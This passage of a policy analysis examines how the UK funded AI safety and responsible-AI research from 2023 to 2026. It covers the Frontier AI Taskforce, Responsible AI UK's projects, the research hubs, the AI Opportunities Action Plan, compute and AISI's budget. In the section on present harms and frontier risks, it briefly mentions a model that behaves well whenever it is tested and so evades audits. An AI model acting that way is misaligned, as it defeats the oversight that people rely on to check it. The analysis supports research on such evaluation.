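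The full £8.5 million equals 8.5 per cent of the taskforce's £100 million, though DSIT did not say that it came from that sum. The government that announced both had left office by the time the £8.5 million could reach anyone.

### Hiring researchers or funding them

The closest thing to a public argument about whether an in-house team was the right use of the money took place at the Lords hearing in September 2023. None of the witnesses asked outright for the £100 million to go to universities, but several of their complaints suggested it.

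Hogarth said that when Parliament wrote rules for IVF in 1990, it could draw on experts in the public sector and universities. In AI, many of the best academics had moved into business, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever, and the most advanced work had moved with them. He said the government was relying on companies "marking their own homework". To check the companies' models properly, it needed its own experts who could examine a model in detail and find out what an attacker could make it do.

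A government team could also get access that a university group could not. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the taskforce deep access to their models, which they might not have offered to a professor who aimed to publish. Government staff could work with the intelligence agencies on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which officials cannot discuss freely with outsiders. Shortly before the summit, the government published a paper on AI's risks that, as Hogarth later wrote, included previously classified information.

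The summit was also seven weeks away, and a grant competition opened in June would have produced very little by November. The taskforce still achieved a good deal for a team of about two dozen researchers. It prepared demonstrations of AI's risks for the summit's first day, and by February 2024 it had begun testing companies' models before release.

Jean Innes, the incoming chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for AI), agreed with him on the main point. She said most of the leading work was happening in companies with huge budgets for staff and chips, so "we cannot do what we have always done". She knew from working in government how hard it was to find technical people there.

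Lawrence supported the taskforce too, but said he felt "a little annoyed" by talk of a lack of expertise in government, which he had been advising for seven years. Drawing on his time at Amazon, he said a company can put its AI specialists in the teams that have the problems or gather them in one central group, which learns fast but has trouble passing on what it knows. Lawrence had chaired a panel that sent DSIT ideas for the taskforce, some of which would have put researchers alongside staff in government call centres. The panel proposed nothing on defence. By September the taskforce was concentrating on national security, leaving the call-centre ideas for later.

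Harding worried that the team lacked breadth. She thought major advances usually came where disciplines met, and Hogarth seemed to be building a team from just one. He replied that he was bringing AI researchers together with national security experts, which was true but only partly answered her concern. Summerfield's arrival five months later answered it better. Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI wanted a different kind of breadth. He said France had put €40 million into open-source AI while Britain was setting up a taskforce to study models made by three or four companies around San Francisco.

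Universities cover a broad range of questions without much planning, because hundreds of people choose their own and some choose odd ones. They also offer independence from government. The taskforce was independent of the companies, at least formally, but Hogarth reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. An academic with a grant can investigate something that ministers would prefer to leave alone, then publish the result. However, some of the most important questions in 2023 concerned models that only the companies and the taskforce could examine.

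The strongest argument for grants seems to be that they train researchers. Hogarth came close to making this argument himself when he told the Lords that frontier researchers were "some of the hardest to hire people in the world". If so, a government that wanted more of them needed somebody to train them, and the taskforce was hiring from the existing supply. Grants pay for the doctoral students and junior researchers who could have filled its vacancies a few years later.

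Lawrence gave the committee one reason to doubt that ordinary grants would have funded AI safety adequately. In the early days of machine learning, he had found it very difficult to get money from EPSRC, whose system, he said, "works very well for established communities". He would not have stayed in academia without European funding. AI safety was a younger field than most in 2023, and academics reviewing applications might well have preferred more familiar work. A dedicated competition could have addressed that problem, and the institute eventually ran one.

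All this makes a convincing case for a team inside government to test unreleased models, but it is a much weaker reason for offering no grants in the first year. Unless the taskforce's other costs were very large, a competition worth £8.5 million would have left most of the £100 million unspent. Staff time was probably the tighter limit, since staff have to write the call, read the applications and chase the reports. Hogarth, who had learned from start-ups that "if you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing", had ten researchers in September 2023 and a summit to prepare for.

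Lawrence thought people were paying too much attention to the taskforce. He told the peers that UKRI was spending around £7 billion a year, and that £100 million was "quite a small investment" by comparison. UKRI had recently announced £30 million for a university-led programme on responsible AI, on top of an earlier £30 million for a hub on trustworthy autonomous systems, run mainly from Southampton. Lawrence was "utterly confused" that hardly anyone had mentioned these investments.

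## What did the research councils' responsible AI programmes of 2023 and 2024 pay for?

The responsible AI programme that Lawrence thought people were ignoring was the largest item in a package of 14 June 2023. Chloe Smith, the stand-in technology secretary, announced it at London Tech Week as £54 million for "secure and trustworthy" AI research. The UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research* and UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* give the same breakdown:

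- £31 million for Responsible AI UK, a consortium with its headquarters at Southampton;
- £13 million for university projects using AI to cut carbon emissions;
- £8 million for two research fellowships at Oxford;
- £2 million for 42 feasibility studies in businesses.

Other accounts of the same package gave lower totals. The University of Southampton's *UK to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023) put it at £52 million, which is the full total minus the £2 million for businesses. Times Higher Education's *Southampton to lead £31 million ethical AI research project* (2023) reported "more than £50 million", and The Engineer's *UKRI pledges £50m to develop 'trustworthy' AI* rounded it to £50 million. Southampton's figure is the closest to what universities stood to gain.

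The business studies were about trustworthy AI, and companies were to look at tools for checking qualities such as an AI system's fairness, safety and privacy. Only businesses could apply to the competition, Innovate UK's *Accelerating trustworthy AI*, which had up to £21 million over two phases. FutureScot reported that the other £19 million went to 21 projects in February 2024.

The £13 million had almost nothing to do with safety. UKRI called for proposals to use AI to reduce greenhouse gas emissions from energy, transport and farming. Ministers listed 13 awards, worth nearly £13.5 million altogether, to universities working on seven projects, though they described the awards as 13 projects. Aberystwyth, Lincoln and Southampton, for example, shared about £1.3 million to use AI in breeding miscanthus, a grass grown for fuel.

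So about £33 million of the £54 million was for making AI trustworthy, and universities could expect at most £31 million of that. One of the Oxford fellows, Alison Noble, also planned some work on the ethics of AI in medical imaging.

### Money from before the summit

Smith said the package complemented the taskforce and the coming safety summit, but UKRI had started on it well before either existed. The University of Cambridge's *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2022), a notice to its own researchers, shows that the call behind Responsible AI UK was open by 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Applications closed on 11 January 2023. In the call, UKRI told applicants to work with the business and culture ministries, because DSIT did not yet exist. The emissions call dates from the same weeks, according to the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence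 research to enable UK's net zero target* (2022).

At that point UKRI still needed approval from the business ministry and the Treasury. The approval seems to have come by 10 March 2023, when UKRI confirmed £250 million for its Technology Missions Fund, a programme for AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology. The Henry Royce Institute's *UKRI announces £250m to secure the UK's world-leading position* (2023) reproduces the announcement. AI's share was £110 million, which Donelan listed in the white paper later that month. It was for cutting emissions, improving healthcare, raising productivity in industries that used little AI, and "an overarching investment in responsible and trustworthy AI". The June package covered subjects as different as miscanthus and machine ethics because the money for both came from the same source.

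UKRI confirmed the fund about six weeks before ministers announced the taskforce's £100 million and nearly eight months before the Bletchley summit, so the summit cannot have caused these awards. UKRI's official reason for them was to increase public trust in AI and so encourage "greater AI technology adoption", which is more or less the white paper's argument. Fear of advanced AI was not the official reason.

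The summit did affect how the programme was presented. In December 2023 the University of Southampton (2023) introduced Responsible AI UK's work by citing the Bletchley Declaration and its call for cooperation.

### How Responsible AI UK passes money on

UKRI funded a single consortium that would fund others. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, runs it with colleagues from universities including Nottingham, King's College London, Cambridge, Swansea, Glasgow and Queen's Belfast. Most of them work on how people and machines interact, on AI's social effects or on dependable computing, and one is a professor of robotic surgery.

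In its original call, UKRI suggested dividing the grant into three roughly equal parts: one for the leadership team and its own research, one for research that the consortium organised, and one for small competitions open to others. Winners would get 80 per cent of their full costs, the usual UKRI rate. King's College London's *King's awarded £5m UKRI funding for AI research* (2023) shows that the university, one of those in charge, received £5 million of the £31 million. This is more than any project the consortium has funded since.

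The announced £31 million may include about £6 million that universities had to find themselves. UKRI offered a grant of £25 million in its call, with £4 million in the first year, £6 million in the second and £5 million in each of the last three. At 80 per cent of the full cost, that grant implies a full cost of £31.25 million, and Cambridge's notice gave the call's total budget as £31.2 million. The universities' share isn't certain, because UKRI had also said it might add £5 million in the second year, and it has consistently described the whole £31 million as its own investment. UKRI added £4 million in 2024, bringing the total to the £35 million that the consortium now quotes.

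The programme began on 1 May 2023, and UKRI's rules allow no spending after 31 March 2028. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* calls it a five-year programme. UKRI wrote in 2024 that the programme would run for four years, presumably counting from that year.

Responsible AI UK's *Vision to Reality* (2024) reports that the consortium received more than 370 applications in its first year and funded 23 projects, about one in 16. The successful teams came from 28 British universities. The document gives the amount distributed as £14.6 million in one place, over £15 million in another and over £17 million in a third, perhaps because some of the totals include training projects that had not yet started.

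Most of that money went to five projects announced in May 2024. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* lists three "keystone" projects, at around £3.5 million each, and two smaller ones on public attitudes (£750,000) and productivity (£650,000). If £14.6 million is the right total for all 23 projects, the other 18 shared less than £3 million, or about £150,000 each. Eleven of those 18 were partnerships with universities abroad, and the other seven aimed to put existing research to use.

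UKRI said the keystone projects covered health and social care, law enforcement and financial services. One project is about policing and the courts, one about medicine and law, and one about health, the media and cultural heritage, but none is clearly about finance. Responsible AI UK's *RAi UK Annual Report 2025* (2025) no longer includes finance in the list of sectors.

The consortium has also made much smaller awards, including £200,000 of collaboration grants. In *RAI UK Awards £200,000 Collaboration Grants to support the UK's Mission*, Responsible AI UK described its projects as closely aligned with the action plan, though the programme was by then at least 20 months old.

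### What two of the projects did

Simone Stumpf at Glasgow leads the keystone project on auditing, Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies, or PHAWM. AI audits check whether a system causes harm, and AI specialists normally do them. Stumpf's team wants patients, teachers, museum staff and others without technical training to be able to do them too, with software to guide them. The systems they are to audit include one that predicts which patients will return to hospital and one that identifies children with insecure attachment to their parents.

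The researchers began with three-hour workshops in which 17 patients, teachers and parents discussed what information an auditor should have and how to measure harm, then criticised mock-ups of the software. Another 96 people, all cultural heritage professionals, took part in six workshops and two evaluation sessions about AI tools for historical collections. Both groups disliked the word "harm" and preferred "event", because they wanted to record both what a system did well and what it did badly. The team released a first version of the software, with open code, in October 2025.

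This finding is modest but useful for designing audits, since a form with questions only about harm will miss half of what users notice. Responsible AI UK's 2025 account of the project includes no result on whether lay auditors catch faults that specialists overlook.

AI Accountability for Policing and Security (AIPAS) was one of the smaller projects. Babak Akhgar and colleagues at Sheffield Hallam University held sessions with police specialists in forensics, counterterrorism, organised crime and child sexual exploitation, and consulted the public across the UK. People broadly supported police use of AI if forces used it responsibly. The team used the sessions and consultation to draw up 12 principles of accountability, which it turned into step-by-step guidance and a tool that forces can use to assess an AI system from purchase to retirement.

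A Cabinet Office minister, Abena Oppong-Asare, saw the results in May 2025 and started discussions about adopting them. Five police forces were reviewing the guidance later that year. That is quick progress for a small grant, although the forces may not use the guidance.

In PROBabLE Futures, the policing keystone project, Marion Oswald of Northumbria University and her colleagues are following the outputs of facial recognition and similar tools through the justice system, from policing to probation. These outputs are probabilities. A police officer may know that a match is only likely, but by the time it reaches a prosecutor or a jury it can look like a fact. The team has brought together mock-trial studies from several countries to see how uncertain AI evidence affects a case.

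### How much of it was alignment or frontier research?

The index of the first 23 projects allows a rough count, with each project counted once under the main purpose given in its published description. An alignment project must be about making AI do what people intend or keeping it under oversight. A frontier project must be about severe risks from the most capable models, and a study that only uses a chatbot fits neither category.

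| Main purpose | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks from frontier models | 0 | none |
| Alignment | 1 | rules for autonomous robots |
| Safety or reliability in high-stakes uses | 2 | language models in medicine and law; AI in aerospace and shipping |
| Fairness, accountability, public voice and governance | 8 | lay auditing; equality law in technical standards |
| Use in a particular sector or group of users | 12 | policing, elections, music, mental health, online learning |

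DOMINOS is the only project counted as alignment, and counting it is generous. Radu Calinescu's team at York writes down the legal, social and ethical rules that a robot should follow, then uses software to look for conflicts and gaps in them. The team also checks whether the robot would still follow the rules after something goes wrong, such as a human error or an attack. One test case is a robot that helps to diagnose patients. This is alignment in the ordinary sense, but alignment researchers who work on frontier models mostly have to deal with models whose rules nobody wrote down.

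Some of the other placements are debatable. AIPAS, for example, is about both accountability and policing, so it could go in either of the last two rows. Moving it would not affect the top of the table. A looser rule would make more difference, because at least five projects, including PHAWM, studied generative AI or large language models in some way. They looked at what happens when a hospital, a school or a small business uses such models, and none tested the models for dangerous abilities.

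AI safety fares slightly better when measured by money instead of number of projects. One of the two projects in the reliability row, the keystone project led by Maria Liakata at Queen Mary University of London, received about £3.5 million, nearly a quarter of the £14.6 million. Her team is building a standard set of tests for language models in medical and legal work, and also plans to improve the models' grasp of time and context. A hospital would want to know how well a model does on all this before buying it, but the work is still far from investigating whether a model would deceive its developers.

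The consortium had added five projects by 2025, including one on artists' stories about AI and one on culturally sensitive ways of writing instructions for chatbots. The additions are therefore unlikely to have changed the balance much.

### Nine hubs and several smaller calls

The research hubs were a larger investment. UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations* (February 2024) announced £80 million from EPSRC for nine hubs, three working on the mathematics behind AI and six on its applications. The applied hubs are large by university standards. Edinburgh's two, in healthcare and electronics, received £24 million, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh secures £24 million boost for AI innovation*. UoB FinTech's *Funding award (£12m EPSRC AI Hub)* (2024) reports £12 million for one of Bristol's.

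C2D3's *Artificial intelligence hubs for real data and for scientific and engineering research* shows that EPSRC asked applicants for the applied hubs to advance AI and "accelerate AI adoption" by working with people who had problems to solve. EPSRC did not set up the hubs to work on safety, but several do work that matters for it.

Newcastle's hub most clearly counts as security research under the definitions AISI now uses. It studies how cyberattacks and bad data affect AI that runs close to where data is collected, such as on a sensor or a vehicle. Lancaster's hub works on building measures of uncertainty into AI, so that a system can signal when its answer is a guess. A second hub at Bristol is looking for ways to make networks of AI systems resilient and trustworthy. University College London's hub works on the subject closest to frontier AI, tools for building generative models responsibly,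 but UKRI mentions no tests for severe risks in its summary.

The healthcare hub at Edinburgh is a borderline case. Its researchers study cause and effect in medical data, which should help prevent a model from treating a coincidence as a sign of disease. Hana Chockler of King's College London, who works on the hub, described the aim as a "robust, safe and trusted AI system" in the university's *King's part of £80 million boost in AI research* (2024). Oxford's hub aims to understand mathematically how AI methods work, and alignment researchers might one day use its results. The hubs for chemistry, electronics and "collective intelligence" (drawing on live data from many people and places) mainly apply AI to other problems.

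Four of the nine hubs have a plausible link to safety or security, or perhaps six on a generous view. UKRI described none of the nine as an alignment hub.

The rest of the "£100 million" came in smaller pieces:

- £9 million for research partnerships with the United States, on safer and more trustworthy AI and on AI for science;
- £7.6 million to extend Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), an arts and humanities programme, to 2027–28;
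- £2 million for ten six-month BRAID studies of what responsible AI means in settings such as schools, museums and police forces.

BRAID also had earlier roots, in a £3.5 million UKRI call titled *Becoming the programme director for Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem*. The call required the successful applicant to work with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society. BRAID's studies are the least related to frontier risk of any in the package. For instance, researchers at Sheffield worked with the Royal Armouries on how AI might present colonial collections to museum visitors without repeating old biases.

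The hub money also seems to predate the summit. The government confirmed funding for hubs in March 2023, and Times Higher Education reported that EPSRC had opened a £60 million AI call in April, probably for the applied hubs. If Bletchley influenced any of this spending, it was most likely the American partnerships, the BRAID extension and the extra £4 million for Responsible AI UK. UKRI announced this funding, £20.6 million in total, after the summit but did not attribute any of it to Bletchley. Camrose credited the government's "pro-innovation approach" for the projects announced in February.

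### Present harms, frontier risks and a missing programme

When Southampton announced the consortium's award, Ramchurn said, "We don't need to fear artificial intelligence, it won't threaten humanity". He thought AI had to be technically safe, but that people would trust it only if researchers also understood how it affected users' wellbeing and rights. He complained to The Engineer that specialists usually tested trustworthy AI in "well-defined settings". A system that passes such tests can still fail on a busy hospital ward, where the notes are incomplete and the nurse has no time to question it.

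There is a good case that this is the safety research most people need. The systems in these projects are already in use or about to be. Liakata pointed out in 2024 that British judges could use language models to summarise cases, and Oswald said that a miscarriage of justice was "only a matter of time". The people at risk are patients and defendants, who usually have no say in which software a hospital or police force buys. Universities were well placed to help them because they had lawyers, doctors and social scientists, as well as links to hospitals and police forces. Most academics lacked the taskforce's access to frontier models, so it made some sense for the research councils to fund other kinds of research.

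The objection to this spending is that UKRI left one of the government's stated worries almost entirely to a small team in Whitehall. By November 2023 ministers had signed a declaration about "catastrophic" harm from frontier AI. The research councils' largest responsible AI programme had four more years to run but no project on that danger. Its methods also don't transfer easily to the problem. Lay auditors can report the harms they see, but a model that behaves well whenever somebody is testing it would pass their audit. Checking for this behaviour takes different experiments and researchers with different training, some of whom a five-year programme could have trained.

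Ramchurn's confidence that AI would not threaten humanity doesn't answer this objection, because the programme was based on that assumption and none of the 23 projects was designed to test it. A lack of models to study didn't fully excuse the gap either, because academics could do useful alignment work on smaller, openly available models, as many already did.

UKRI had not ruled such work out. Its original call listed AI that is "reliable, robust, safe and secure" among the gaps to fill, and one of the three keystone themes was addressing AI's harms. But the consortium chose its themes after four public meetings and 22 roundtables, mostly with people who already worked on responsible AI or wanted to use it. The projects reflect those people's priorities, which were fairness, accountability and practical use. Lawrence described a similar problem to the Lords, in which the funding system serves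 established communities well. It is unclear how many alignment researchers applied.

The broad agenda therefore looks like a sound use of £31 million, though relying on it alone looks like a mistake. Cancelling the work on policing or medical AI to pay for frontier research would not have been sensible. A separate competition a third of the size would have funded a respectable number of alignment projects. The Technology Missions Fund could support a specialised call when ministers had a specific aim, as its £13 million for cutting emissions shows.

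The programme has since moved a little closer to frontier risk. Ramchurn was a senior adviser on the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, the successor to the "State of the Science" report promised at Bletchley, though he concentrated on AI's sustainability. Bashar Nuseibeh, a software engineering professor at the Open University who became the consortium's research chair in July 2025, wants more work on dependable AI engineering. UKRI's 2026 strategy keeps responsible and trustworthy AI as a priority, so UKRI will probably still use the label after the grant ends.

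## What did the AI Opportunities Action Plan promise researchers, and where did safety fit?

Labour came to power in July 2024 with separate plans for promoting AI and making it safe. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, announced both on 26 July in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). He commissioned Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, to write an action plan for growth and the wider use of AI. He also promised a law that would place requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful models and give AISI "a permanent remit".

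Clifford's terms of reference, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), left out safety. They covered how Britain could build a competitive AI industry, raise productivity, improve public services and strengthen what adoption depended on, such as data and infrastructure. That day's press release, the UK government's *AI expert to lead Action Plan*, quoted Kyle, Clifford and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, on growth and did not mention the law.

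Clifford also chaired ARIA, which Kyle's ministry funded, so under the terms of reference officials were to help him manage any conflicts of interest. He recommended no extra money for ARIA, but he cited it as a model for allocating computing time. Keir Starmer later appointed Clifford as his adviser on carrying out the plan, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser*.

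### The £1.3 billion that was never budgeted

A week after the commission, universities learned that Kyle had shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects. BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported that £800 million of this was for an exascale supercomputer at Edinburgh, about 50 times faster than any in the country, and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource (AIRR). DSIT said it faced "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments" and that the Conservatives had promised the £1.3 billion without ever budgeting for it.

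Andrew Griffith, by then in opposition, replied that officials had expected DSIT to underspend that year. Both claims could be true, since one year's underspend would not pay for a machine that takes several years to build and run. Little progress had been made with the £500 million. In March 2024 Saqib Bhatti, then a minister, had told Parliament that UKRI was still looking for sites for the new AIRR machines. The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding* reported that a further £300 million already in place for AIRR was not cut.

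Kyle had therefore mostly cancelled spending that had been announced but not budgeted for, but universities make plans based on announcements. Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building to house its machine. In November Kyle told a parliamentary committee that the project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024).

### What the plan asked for, and what the government agreed to

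The government published Clifford's 50 recommendations on 13 January 2025 as DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Its reply, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), came out the same day and agreed to 47 of them. It partly agreed to two more and, on copyright, pointed to a consultation. These are the recommendations that matter most to university researchers:

| No. | Clifford's recommendation | Government's answer | Deadline |
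|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A long-term computing plan with a ten-year investment commitment | Agreed to a strategy and a ten-year "roadmap" | Spring 2025 |
| 2 | Expand AIRR at least 20 times by 2030 | Agreed; would start on a machine to double capacity | 2030–31 |
| 3 | Programme directors with freedom to award AIRR time | Agreed to publish "mission-focused plans" for awarding it | Spring 2025 |
| 6 | Computing partnerships with other countries | Agreed to set out an approach | Spring 2025 |
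| 7–12 | Better data for researchers, including at least five important public data sets | Agreed to explore how | Details by summer 2025 |
| 15 | Help universities train more AI graduates | Agreed | Autumn 2027 |
| 18 | A scholarship scheme, starting with 100 students | Agreed; level of study still open | Autumn 2026 |
| 20 | Headhunt elite researchers, including for AISI | Agreed to consider how | Spring 2026 |
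| 21 | Easier visas for graduates of top AI universities | Partly agreed | Summer 2025 |
| 22 | 40 Turing AI Fellowships, 15 of them a new type | Agreed to expand fellowships; no number | Autumn 2026 |
| 23 | Support and grow AISI | Agreed; funding left to Spending Reviews | Spring 2025 |
| 29 | Invest in assurance tools, partly by expanding AISI's systemic AI safety grants | Agreed to "seek to prioritise" money at Spending Reviews | Spring 2026 |
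| 30 | Consider the full potential of the Alan Turing Institute | Agreed to work with it and UKRI | Update in autumn 2025 |
| 50 | A new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to back British frontier AI | Agreed | Details by spring 2025 |

The table has no funding column because neither document gives a public funding figure for any of these recommendations. "Agree" often meant that the government accepted a smaller version of what Clifford recommended. He asked for a ten-year investment commitment, but the government agreed only to a roadmap, and it answered his request for 40 fellowships with only a general promise of more.

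The AI Opportunities Action Plan did not ask for a general increase in research council grants for AI. It mostly offered universities computers, data and people, on the theory that good researchers will go where these are plentiful. The main exception was assurance, which means checking that an AI system does what its seller claims. Expanding AISI's systemic safety grants would have put more money into competitions that academics could enter. Of the plan's 50 recommendations, only numbers 23 and 29 were directly about paying for safety research. Four others in the same chapter were mainly about getting regulators to help innovators, although the chapter's heading refers to "safe and trusted" AI.

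### Safety as a way to grow

Clifford's main argument for safety was economic. He wrote that regulation, safety and assurance had "the power to drive innovation and economic growth", and gave Britain's cyber security industry as an example. He praised AISI as "a significant and growing source of international influence for the UK". He also wrote that the government must protect people from AI's most significant risks, but that it must do so without blocking AI's potential.

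Ministers had already made the economic argument in the white paper of March 2023. By that November they had added a second reason, the danger of "catastrophic" harm from frontier models, and it was this reason that led them to set up the institute. But Clifford mentioned neither catastrophic harm nor the problem of keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions.

His view of uncertainty had also changed. In 2023 he had told MPs that nobody could predict what the next models would be able to do, which was a reason to test them. In the plan he again expected rapid progress, but concluded that the risks from "underinvesting and underpreparing" were much greater than the risks of the opposite, by which he seems to have meant spending too much on computers and talent rather than building something dangerous. This is a reasonable argument for buying computers, but it doesn't help much in deciding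 how many should be used for safety research.

The plan also made an argument for safety based on industrial policy. Clifford thought that the countries with leading AI companies would decide the systems' values and how safe they were, so Britain needed "national champions" at the frontier if it wanted a say. But a British champion would have the same commercial reasons to hurry as other countries' AI companies, and the government would have a new reason to let it hurry.

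The government's reply kept the older justification. In answering recommendation 23, DSIT promised to consult on a law to protect citizens from "critical risks" posed by the next generation of the most powerful models. The civil servants' table therefore described the danger more directly than the plan itself did. But Kyle told MPs that day, "We have led the world on AI safety", in UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), then turned to Britain's new responsibility to lead on AI's opportunities.

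### The money came in June

In January 2025 the government committed very little new money to researchers. It extended the life of ARCHER2, Edinburgh's existing supercomputer, to November 2026. It also started on the business case to request funding for the new AIRR machine. It left decisions on AISI's budget and the systemic safety grants to the Spending Review.

When the review came in June, Reeves allocated £2 billion to the action plan for 2026–27 to 2029–30. According to Highways Magazine, the money would pay for the AIRR expansion, new university courses, fellowships, scholarships and a fund for adopting AI in the public sector, among other things. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted £240 million for AISI and up to £750 million for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh. Kyle had shelved the previous plan for an Edinburgh supercomputer ten months earlier. DSIT expects the new machine to open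 in 2027 and replace ARCHER2.

Whether £240 million let AISI "grow", as Clifford had recommended, depends on how many years it covers. Over four years it comes to £60 million a year, slightly less than the £65 million that Camrose had quoted for the Conservatives' pledge. Over three years it comes to £80 million a year. AISI's own figure of £66 million a year matches neither calculation.

A month later, DSIT published its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), which had been due in spring. In it, Kyle promised "up to £2 billion" for public computing by 2030, mainly over £1 billion for AIRR and the £750 million for Edinburgh. This is a different sum from Reeves's £2 billion, which also covered scholarships and other schemes. Both include the AIRR expansion, so adding them together would count it twice.

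### Twenty times what?

The target is to expand AIRR's capacity from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 in 2030. One AI exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. DSIT planned to buy some of the extra capacity as dedicated supercomputers and rent the rest from cloud companies, with annual investment passing £300 million in 2029.

Clifford calculated that by 2030 each pound spent on AI processors would buy eight times as much computing, so 20 times the capacity would need only about two and a half times the spending on processors. But he also assumed that AI's computing requirements would keep growing fourfold each year, or about 1,000-fold over five years. If he was right, researchers' needs would be about 50 times larger relative to public capacity at the end of the decade than at the start, even after the twentyfold expansion.

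Twenty times the computing capacity would let academic safety researchers run many more experiments on small, openly available models, although it would not let them train anything close to a frontier model.

### Who gets the time?

Clifford wanted AIRR run by programme directors who could quickly give large amounts of computing to a few projects of national importance, because "spreading large amounts of compute thinly will have little impact". DSIT took up the idea in the roadmap under slogans such as "big bets over small wins" and "inclusivity, but not equality". It divided capacity into three tracks:

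- general use, for shorter projects by academics, public bodies and companies;
- mission-driven science, awarded through themed calls in fields such as fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology;
- dedicated capacity for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which each decide how to use their share.

DSIT did not say how large AISI's share would be, and the trade body techUK said the new model needed more detail.

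A university safety group does not clearly fit any of these. It can apply for general use through the Gateway route, which by January 2026 was open to academics with no closing date, according to the UK government. The quicker Rapid Access route is open only to small and medium-sized organisations developing products. It offers up to 20,000 processor-hours, enough to run about nine processors continuously for three months.

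The larger awards have followed other priorities. In June 2025 the Sovereign AI Unit invited university groups to apply for AIRR time in four areas. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) lists these as fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security. An alignment team might have qualified under the first, although the unit particularly wanted "embodied AI", such as robots. The next big call, the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), was for AI in science.

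AISI has its own guaranteed track, so some safety work gets computing time. It is much less clear whether academics can get any for safety work without working with AISI. The only university project the government named as having received time through the Sovereign AI Unit was MACE, a Cambridge model for simulating materials. The government may well have given general-use time to safety projects without announcing it, since such allocations rarely get a press release.

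### Thirty-eight out of fifty

In January 2026, a year after the plan, the UK government counted 38 of the 50 commitments as met (*AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded the result "a solid C", perhaps a B minus, and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

Researchers had gained most in computing. Isambard-AI had opened at Bristol, the government had earmarked up to £250 million for cloud capacity, and it planned to increase Cambridge's supercomputing capacity sixfold by spring. Ministers presented Isambard-AI as progress towards the twentyfold expansion. That is generous, because the target's baseline of 21 exaFLOPS already includes the machine. The UK government's infographic for the update shows that capacity only reached 21 exaFLOPS in 2025, the year Isambard-AI opened. Ministers deserve some credit, though,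 for not using the 2024 capacity of 2 exaFLOPS as the baseline, which would have put them about halfway to the target when Isambard-AI opened.

Later in 2026 Starmer announced £750 million for another AIRR machine, separate from the £750 million one at Edinburgh, which would combine established processors with newer designs. The UK government called it a continuation of the AIRR expansion, so the money probably overlaps with the £1 billion already promised. The government was still seeking a host when it invited expressions of interest. In January 2025 it had promised to settle the site and suppliers for its first new AIRR machine within the year.

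The government had given over £100 million to a National Data Library and begun asking researchers which data sets they wanted. The first scholarships had also started.

The government made reasonable progress on the safety recommendations. AISI had its £240 million and, by the government's count, had tested 30 models and had ten papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. To support assurance, the government had created an £11 million innovation fund, due to open that spring, and a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. But it said nothing about expanding the systemic safety grants, the part of recommendation 29 most likely to benefit academics. The Sovereign AI Unit had up to £500 million to back British AI companies, about twice AISI's settlement.

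### The law that did not arrive

The update also did not mention the promised law on frontier AI. Labour had included it in its election manifesto and in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which lists a government's planned laws. Nine days later Kyle said he would consult on it "shortly". In January 2025 the deadline for consulting was spring. On 31 March 2025 Feryal Clark, a junior minister, told Parliament that the government was still refining its proposals and would consult "in due course".

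By autumn 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, was arguing that Britain might not need an AI bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that he told Labour's conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought he was "overstating the position". A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks being sued, but probably isn't committing a crime. Narayan was more open to legislation in his speech at Imperial on 12 October, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary."

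MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought it was necessary. In their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, they pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and sees new models before release only because companies choose to cooperate. They listed ten gaps in the government's powers. The government cannot, for example, demand access to a model, require companies to report dangerous incidents or stop a release.

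The missing law matters to universities mainly because AISI has become one of their funders. Ministers can easily change a body that has no Act of Parliament behind it. They renamed AISI in February 2025, a month after promising to put it into law. In July 2026 they moved it to the centre of government through an announcement, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. A statutory remit would make it harder to drop safety research quietly, but it would not protect the grants. ARIA has its own Act and still has to ask for its budget at each Spending Review.

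### Did Labour demote safety?

There is a strong case that safety became a lower priority for the government. Ministers commissioned a plan on AI without asking about safety, spoke of Britain's leadership on AI safety in the past tense, and left their one promise of a safety law unfulfilled for over two years. They also gave more of their AI funding to computers and companies than to safety.

The reply is that the government kept the institute, funded it and guaranteed it computing time. In the 2026 update, it called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth". On this view, the plan gave safety a more secure position than Sunak had given it, because every minister wants growth, while interest in catastrophic risk comes and goes.

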